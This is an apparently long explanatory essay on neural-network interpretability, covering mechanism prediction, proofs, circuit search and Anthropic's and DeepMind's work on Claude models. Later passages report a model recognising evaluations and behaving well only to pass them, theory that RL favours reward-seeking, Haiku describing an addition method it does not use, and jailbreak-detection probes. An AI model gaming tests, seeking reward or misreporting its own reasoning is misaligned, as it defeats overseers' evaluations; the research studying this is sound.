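A theory of this kind can also keep researchers from giving up too soon. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much messier method than for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the method looked messy because researchers were looking for the wrong waves. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 starting from 3^0 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore amounts to adding their exponents,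 2 and 3, which gives 3^5, or 5. The networks turn multiplication into addition in the same way, and their weights look simple once the numbers are arranged by exponent.

In all of these tasks, a known rule gives the right answer for every possible input. The derivations also mostly concern two-layer networks, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training. The derivations show that a training recipe can predict a mechanism, but not that it usually does so in practice.

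### The shape of an ideal reader's beliefs

Text rarely has a single right continuation, so networks that predict it require a different theory. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues asked what a transformer must keep track of to predict a random source as well as possible.

One of their examples is a source that repeats three steps: write 0, write 1, write 0 or 1 at random. An ideal reader who starts at an unknown point gives each step a 1/3 probability of coming next. If the reader then sees a 1, the step that always writes 1 is twice as likely to have produced it as the random step, so the random step now has a 2/3 probability of coming next and the step that always writes 0 has a 1/3 probability. If the reader then sees a 0, the steps that always write 0 and always write 1 are equally likely to come next.

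In general, let η be the row of probabilities the reader currently gives to the source's hidden states. Let T(x) be the table of chances that the source writes x while moving from each state to each other state. After seeing x, the reader's new probabilities are

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Shai and colleagues call such a set of probabilities a belief state. When the source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. All the points that a reader could reach form a shape that depends only on the source. For some sources the shape is a fractal, with similar patterns at every scale.

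Shai and colleagues calculated one such fractal and trained a transformer on text from its source. They then searched the network's 64-dimensional activations for a flat slice that matched the predicted points, and found one that closely resembled the fractal. The resemblance appeared gradually during training. The match held when they used 20% of the data to find the slice and checked it on the other 80%. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which point belonged to which text, so it was not just a product of searching for the right slice.

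An ideal reader needs to know more than the probabilities for the next symbol. After 0 1, the reader of the three-step source knows that the random digit comes next, but after 1 0, the reader doesn't know which of two steps comes next. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the symbols after that have different probabilities. In an experiment with a source that has many such ties, distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The belief states showed up when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers, but not in the last layer alone, where only the next symbol matters.

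This is a real prediction, because the fractal is unlikely to appear by accident. It covers what information the network holds, but not how the network computes it. Piotrowski and colleagues addressed the computation in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). A transformer's attention reads earlier symbols in parallel, so it can't update its probabilities one symbol at a time as an ideal reader would. They built this restriction into the equations and predicted parts of the mechanism, including the attention pattern of a one-layer transformer.

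This is hard to apply to commercial language models because nobody can list the hidden states behind human writing. Researchers could still look for belief states in a small part of language that they understand well, such as the rules of a board game, but the fractal experiments don't show which parts a model has learned.

### What next-word prediction does to language models

The letter-counting result showed that the training objective can suggest where a language model will make mistakes. McCoy and colleagues ran a similar test in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), using a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely. As with letter counting, the objective predicts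 the model's bias toward likely text but not the mechanism behind it.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, receive further training that rewards correct answers. If the objective shapes the errors, this extra training should reduce the bias. McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and found that it did much better overall. It still did better when the answer was likely, and it needed less working in those cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, and one that can write and run a short decoding program should be little affected. The o1 result shows that the bias can persist after reasoning training, but it is weak evidence of how large the bias is in the models of late 2026.

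### Laws that hold across sizes

The most widely used predictions, the scaling laws for a model's loss, ignore mechanisms altogether. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known one in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Doubling the number of weights would lower it by about 0.02, and doubling the text by about 0.03. A company can use these estimates to plan an expensive training run.

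The exponents in scaling laws come from fitting curves to trained models. Simon and colleagues list predicting these laws from theory as an open problem, so the laws are closer to reliable observations than to explanations.

The rule for transferring learning rates does have a derivation. Suppose a neuron adds up inputs of size 1, and a training step changes each of its weights by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output. With 100 inputs, the output rises by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, it rises by 10, which could easily make training fail. Dividing the step size for these weights by the number of inputs keeps the change the same at any width. The full method also adjusts the starting weights and treats different layers differently. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues used it to tune settings on a model with 40 million weights and apply them to one with 6.7 billion. The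 rule is a design principle for training, but it doesn't predict what the wider network will learn.

Recent results from OpenAI also show a limit of scaling laws. In November 2026 the company published a record of how well its successive models predict unseen text from its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss, a measure of prediction error, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further gain takes more compute than the last.

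This doesn't refute the scaling laws, since each describes what happens when people enlarge one recipe. A better architecture, better data or a better learning rule can change every number in the formula, so a law fitted to one recipe can't forecast progress while people keep improving recipes. The same caution applies to predictions about mechanisms, since changing the weight decay was enough to prevent the adding circuit from forming.

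### Traits, data and chance

Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a language model is trained on its own scored answers, strengthens whatever produced the high scores. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread through a model at this stage. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward itself.

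As a rough example, suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts divided equally among 10 tasks. A trick that works on only one task can earn reward in 100 attempts, while a general habit of working out what the scorer will reward can earn it in all 1,000. With 100 tasks, a one-task trick can earn reward in only 10 attempts, but the general habit can still earn it in all 1,000. Developers often vary the tasks so that the model will learn something general, but this can also favor the unwanted habit.

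The framework concerns tendencies, so finding out whether a particular model seeks reward still requires testing it or looking inside it. Inspecting the training data is not enough either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Random starting weights also make it harder to predict what forms inside a network. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starts. All four learned the same algorithm, but they used three or four frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies differed between networks. All five networks finished memorising at about the same time but began to generalise at different times. The recipe determined the kind of mechanism, but the starting weights probably determined which frequencies it used and when the network began to generalise.

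These details hardly matter for an adding network, because any good set of frequencies gives the right answers. They may matter much more in networks trained on language, such as Saphra's text classifiers, which generalised differently from run to run. Saphra told Quanta Magazine about one type of language model in which a certain internal structure appeared and the model then quickly improved at some difficult points of grammar. Researchers had to look inside the models during training to learn this, because they could not tell from the recipe what the structure would be.

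## Whether explanations of networks are short, complete and unique

Researchers who look inside a trained network hope to find an explanation much shorter than its list of weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that this is unlikely for an advanced model, because nobody could compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph. Whether they are right about a given network depends on what it has learned.

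The size of a network sets a maximum length for its shortest description, but the description may be far shorter. The adding network with 113 positions on its clock handles 12,769 possible sums, and one line states the rule behind all the answers. A second network with the same number of weights could be trained to memorise a table of 12,769 random answers. There are 113^12769 such tables, so describing a typical one takes about 12,769 × log₂ 113 ≈ 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

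A language model probably contains both kinds of learning. Its facts may need a list as long as a dictionary, but the procedures that use them could still be short. An account of a single behaviour, such as the nine-connection circuit for quotation marks, can also be short, however much else the model has learned.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

It is easy to give a short explanation of a network if nobody checks what it leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a strict check in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network performs well. Running a network on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the calculation.

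Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. A single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so in the list 10, 12, 20, 23, the number 23 gets about 40 times as much attention as 20, while 10 and 12 get almost none.

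Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. Three of them illustrate the trade-off between a proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees:

| How the proof works | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one case | 2 million | 70.2% |

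The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. It relies on a mathematical argument that a network of this type must handle a varied list correctly if it correctly handles certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second but guarantees much less.

In several of the short proofs, Gross and colleagues replaced the network's table of attention scores with a single pattern in which attention depends only on a number's size. This pattern fits some of the 151 networks better than others, and proofs of the same length tend to guarantee higher accuracy for the networks it fits better. This is good evidence that the method measures how faithful an explanation is.

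Even small unexplained parts of a network can ruin a proof, because whoever writes it has to assume that they do as much harm as possible. Suppose that 100 unexplained terms each add 0.1 to the right answer's lead or subtract 0.1 from it. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 (0.1 × √100), but the proof has to allow for 10. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input, then

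error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

If each layer can multiply an error by up to 3, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 over ten layers. Real errors usually grow far less, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. When they approximated each of the weight matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors were small, but the resulting guarantee was worthless. So a worthless guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong about anything important.

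Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of four or five objects. Its new explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier explanations did.

People had to write such proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes all of a model's layers with one set of features. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave meaningful guarantees for a single layer but not for the whole model. It treats each neuron as if one feature determined its output, but the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of a typical neuron's input. Training the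 crosscoder differently raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the gap may be partly due to the crosscoder itself.

A proof that a network is right 95% of the time does not rule out a rare and dangerous failure. A short proof can also be hard for a person to follow. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which also grades explanations by their length, acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity and are therefore a poor model of human readers.

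### Tiny networks that resist explanation

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to settle for explaining how a network typically behaves instead of assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, is developing explanations of this sort. ARC conjectures that when a network has a regularity that would be an extraordinary coincidence if its weights were random, something in the network's structure explains it. For example, a network with random weights would be very unlikely to choose the right one of ten positions 95% of the time.

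To test this idea, ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy calculated from its weights. ARC compares this with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. ARC's more precise conjecture is roughly that, given suitable hints, an estimate from the weights can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

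ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection from 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second largest. The smallest of these has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand. After reading x₀ and x₁, its two neurons hold

max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁)

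For 3 followed by 5, these are 2 and 0, and the network picks the first position because the first neuron is larger.

The trained version is slightly inaccurate. It compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the difference between a₀ and a₁ can only help. In the other two they need to be equal, but they match only to within about 1 part in 2,048. ARC calculated from this that the network should make a mistake about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

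ARC also measures, in bits, how much luck an explanation leaves unaccounted for. A yes-or-no fact that could equally well have gone the other way adds 1 bit, and a match to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The explanation of the 10-weight network leaves about 40 bits in total. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the amount of selection that training needed to find the network, and it judges that the 10-weight network plausibly meets this standard.

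The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 weights and reads three numbers. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Two of its neurons together track the largest number so far. One holds the largest number before the latest, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. After 3, 7, the neurons hold about 3 and 4, and after 3, 7, 5 they hold about 7 and 0. A third neuron holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Two more do the same after leaving out one particular earlier number. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second largest.

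ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built ones, and the other 11 neurons have mostly dense connections. ARC also had no way to track the errors in its approximations, so it could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

Volunteers have since found that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest, and that removing almost any neuron badly reduces its accuracy. They learned much of this by watching the network run, whereas ARC wants an estimate derived from the weights.

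ARC thinks researchers would practically have to understand such networks fully before they could fully understand language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That seems right, and it makes complete explanations of large models look very far off. It matters less for partial explanations, since by most researchers' standards ARC did find out what five of the neurons do. A network this small may also be unusually hard to understand for its size, because it needs all of its neurons.

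ARC's conjecture could also be true without helping anyone understand networks. ARC hopes to find algorithms that produce estimates automatically, and it says its approach is perhaps not "interpretability". People could still use such an estimate to anticipate a failure too rare for sampling to find, even if nobody could follow the reasoning behind it.

### Two ways to add

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have a nearly full explanation of a trained network, but that explanation doesn't fit every network that learns the task. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm in networks very similar to the one Nanda and colleagues had studied. They named the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

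A Clock network multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b to get the point for a + b. A Pizza network averages the two points instead. With seven positions and a frequency of 1, the points for 3 and 5 are (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97), and their average is (−0.56, −0.27). This lies in the direction of 4, halfway between 3 and 5. Doubling its angle gives the direction of 8, which is the same as 1, the right answer. The score for a possible answer c is

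|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the distance from the centre of the circle to the average of the two points, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance is 0.62 for 3 and 5, and it is small when the two points are nearly opposite each other. For 0 and 3 it is only 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2, so a network with several frequencies can still get the answer.

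Zhong and colleagues found that networks switch abruptly from one algorithm to the other as their width and attention strength change. Many networks also run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

At first, researchers knew that the middle layer of a Pizza network doubles the angle only because they had tried every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so. If s is the angle of the average and t is the angle of a possible answer, then

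∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − t)

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when t is twice s. Each neuron has its own value of φ and in effect computes the area of one thin rectangle under this curve, and the neurons together approximate the whole integral. Yip and colleagues used this account to prove a limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

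"The Clock and the Pizza" also explains why the outputs of Pizza networks resemble the Clock's more closely than the formula suggests. The networks use additional frequencies, each double one of the main ones, to make up for weak outputs on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Someone who judged by the outputs alone could therefore have identified the wrong algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a common description of both kinds of network. On this account, each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the network combines this information, much as the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together identify any number from 0 to 14. If this is correct, the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same abstract computation in different ways, as decimal and binary cash registers do. Researchers would need the common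 description to say what such networks share, and the separate ones to predict the effect of altering a neuron.

### Many circuits in one network

Two networks that add in different ways can each have one correct explanation. It would be more troubling if a single network had several explanations that contradicted each other and all passed the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could examine every possible circuit.

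One study's main example is a neural network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes the XOR of two binary digits. When the researchers ran every part of the network on its own, they found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps consistent with its neurons' activity.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as

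(A or B) and not (A and B)

or as

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

When both inputs are 1, the intermediate value "A or B" is true in the first method, while both halves of the second are false. Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms by changing the neurons that supposedly held the intermediate values and checking that the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each of the two algorithms.

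These numbers partly reflect how easy the tests were to pass. A circuit that can compute XOR with the rest of the network removed may not be the one the whole network relies on. XOR also has only four cases, so testing them rules out few interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no noticeable further drop beyond four operations.

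Making a network larger does not seem to make its explanation unique. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation. Their layer-by-layer test of an explanation is stricter than requiring a circuit to work by itself. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest requiring researchers to account for the neurons they leave out. This requirement would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but it might still leave several.

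Some scientists would accept more than one explanation of a network if each predicted its behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motions. Multiple explanations are more of a problem for someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model, because disabling one circuit may leave another that can produce the same behaviour.

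Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they have seen signs of the same problem. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), one widely used method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour. The change alone doesn't show whether the model handles the paraphrases differently or the method is unreliable.

### The cost of finding a circuit

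A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, too many to try one by one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network, even for one input, is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would therefore also solve many other difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

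One of their proofs starts from the problem of finding k people in a crowd who all know each other. They show how to build a neural network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. It contains a working circuit of

k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons exactly when the crowd contains such a group. For four people this is 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest circuit in every network could therefore quickly find the largest group of mutual acquaintances in any crowd.

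*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by the same researchers, extends these results to many related questions. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks, and even getting reliably close to the smallest circuit is hard. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is probably harder still.

Less ambitious searches can be fast. Researchers can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. For 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests and leaves a working circuit with at least one neuron it needs, though the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated tool finds circuits of roughly this kind, which would explain why its results often include unnecessary parts.

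The hardness results also concern the worst case. They imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, such as those built to encode a puzzle about acquaintances, but a fast method could still work on the networks people train. Fitting a neural network perfectly to its training data is also NP-hard in general, yet gradient descent often does it. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find.

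Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That is a fair reading of the results for ordinary networks, but it may not apply to sparse networks like those Gao and colleagues trained, which lack most of the connections that make the search for circuits difficult.

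## How much of today's large models can be explained

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a commercial language model, so researchers use approximate tools to look for partial circuits. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one of the most detailed attempts, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in March 2025. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers first needed better parts to describe.

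### Splitting activations into features

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used to rewrite the curve neurons' activations as a sum of a few directions. Researchers train it on activations recorded while the model reads a large amount of text. Let x̂ be the autoencoder's copy of the activations x, and let fᵢ be the strength it gives to each direction, which cannot be negative. In the simplest version, training lowers

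‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second adds up the strengths, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Nobody specifies which features the autoencoder should find.

The penalty is necessary because, with more directions than neurons, many combinations of strengths produce the same activations. The earlier example of superposition had three directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 give the activations (0.5, 0.87), but so do strengths of 3, 3 and 2. The first set adds up to 2 and the second to 8, so the penalty favours the first. Researchers who use this penalty are assuming that the model uses only a few features at a time. They then label each direction by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

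An autoencoder describes what a layer contains, but not how later layers use it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Anthropic's method, therefore used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. It is trained to predict the output of each layer's neurons, using features that read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

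### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph maps how the active features contributed to one output on one prompt. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features. This replacement is not very accurate. In a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

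To study a given prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the features missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

After these steps, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

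contribution = activity of the first feature × weight between them

A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives, each of which is another feature's activity multiplied by a weight. For example, if two features have activities of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6, for a total of 0.4. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes that matter least, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

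The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to test it on the original. Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, and the researchers note that the two routes form a feed-forward loop, one of the patterns Alon described in cells.

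### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku uses two main routes to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

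Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a last digit, the last-digit route shut down but the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the two routes well, but the account doesn't predict every effect of changing them.

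There is a good reason for the features that respond to pairs of digits. Suppose that a single feature tried to recognise sums of 5 directly. Its input would be g(a) + h(b), where g and h are the contributions of the two numbers, and it would be active whenever this was above zero. But

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

so if the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which are not sums of 5. The network needs an intermediate step, and the pair features provide it. This applies to any network whose units add up their inputs in this way, so it is a design principle in the strict sense. It shows that something has to come between the numbers and their sum, but not that the something has to be pairs of last digits.

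The pair feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no obvious sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The researchers still don't know how a citation triggers the addition.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method people learn at school, but the graph for that conversation contained the same two routes as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding during training without anyone describing that method.

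The graph may not be the only good description of the method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way language models represent numbers and found waves like those in the Clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary, though some of the features in their own account, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, cannot be described as waves.

### What the graphs leave out

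Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published the successes, so their examples are not typical of the method's results.

The most serious omission is attention. The graphs include the information that attention moves from one token to another, but not why it moves that information. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, offering three dates, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from a feature for text that follows a "B". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct date.

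Researchers have since explained some cases of this kind. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm interact with a refusal feature and turn attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although two-option questions are much simpler than most of what people ask a model.

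Error nodes also leave gaps in the explanation. When someone asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity is sometimes important. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, researchers may need to find out what suppressed the "can't answer" features.

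Larger transcoders capture more of the model, but they can also divide it too finely. Ameisen and colleagues looked at 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, only features that covered some. These features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A person who wants to know what makes the model write "during" would have to combine several features.

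### A contest with a simpler method

Researchers have no list of a model's true features to compare with the ones they find. They can instead test whether the features they find are useful for a task people already want done. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this in March 2025. Their task was detecting harmful requests from users, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals.

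The simple method for this job is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers choose the numbers by training the probe on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues compared this probe with one that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the second to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

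They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with one feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fit them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

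The autoencoder also seems to have discarded relevant information, since a linear probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals. This is evidence about the autoencoder more than about the model, and Smith and colleagues don't conclude from it that the model lacks features. The model might not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts.

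The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant details, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the main test. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect such accidental patterns.

### The turn to narrower aims

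In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable task that tracks progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

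One of their reasons was disappointment with their work on sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 improving, mainly by reducing the error in the copies. They didn't know how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, and they saw no sign that it would disappear. Models also often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the results hard to interpret. And models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so tracing how a model produces a single token covers less and less of what it does.

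The other main reason was that newer models behave in ways worth investigating even with crude tools. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that tracked whether the model thought it was being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

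In 2022, a commenter imagined almost exactly this discovery and thought it unrealistically optimistic. The researchers didn't need to identify the circuit the model used to recognise tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction. Interfering with activations can have side effects, so it is still hard to be sure that such a change affects only the model's awareness of being tested.

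Leo Gao replied that complete understanding is still worth attempting. Another critic argued that scientists seldom know in advance what a discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin, in this critic's view, could not have planned their work around its practical effects, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. A defender of the new approach answered that most progress comes from modest steps. These arguments are compatible if some people work on each goal, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several. The disagreement is mostly about which goal the next researcher should pursue.

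Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, arguing that they may be poor at acting on concepts people already have in mind but are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The harmful-intent test gave researchers the concept and thousands of labelled examples, the conditions that best suit a linear probe. Nanda's team largely agrees, and credits autoencoders with helping to extract a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The distinction seems fair, though it makes autoencoders more a way to generate hypotheses than to explain a whole model.

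### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts. Over the past year, it has shifted to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

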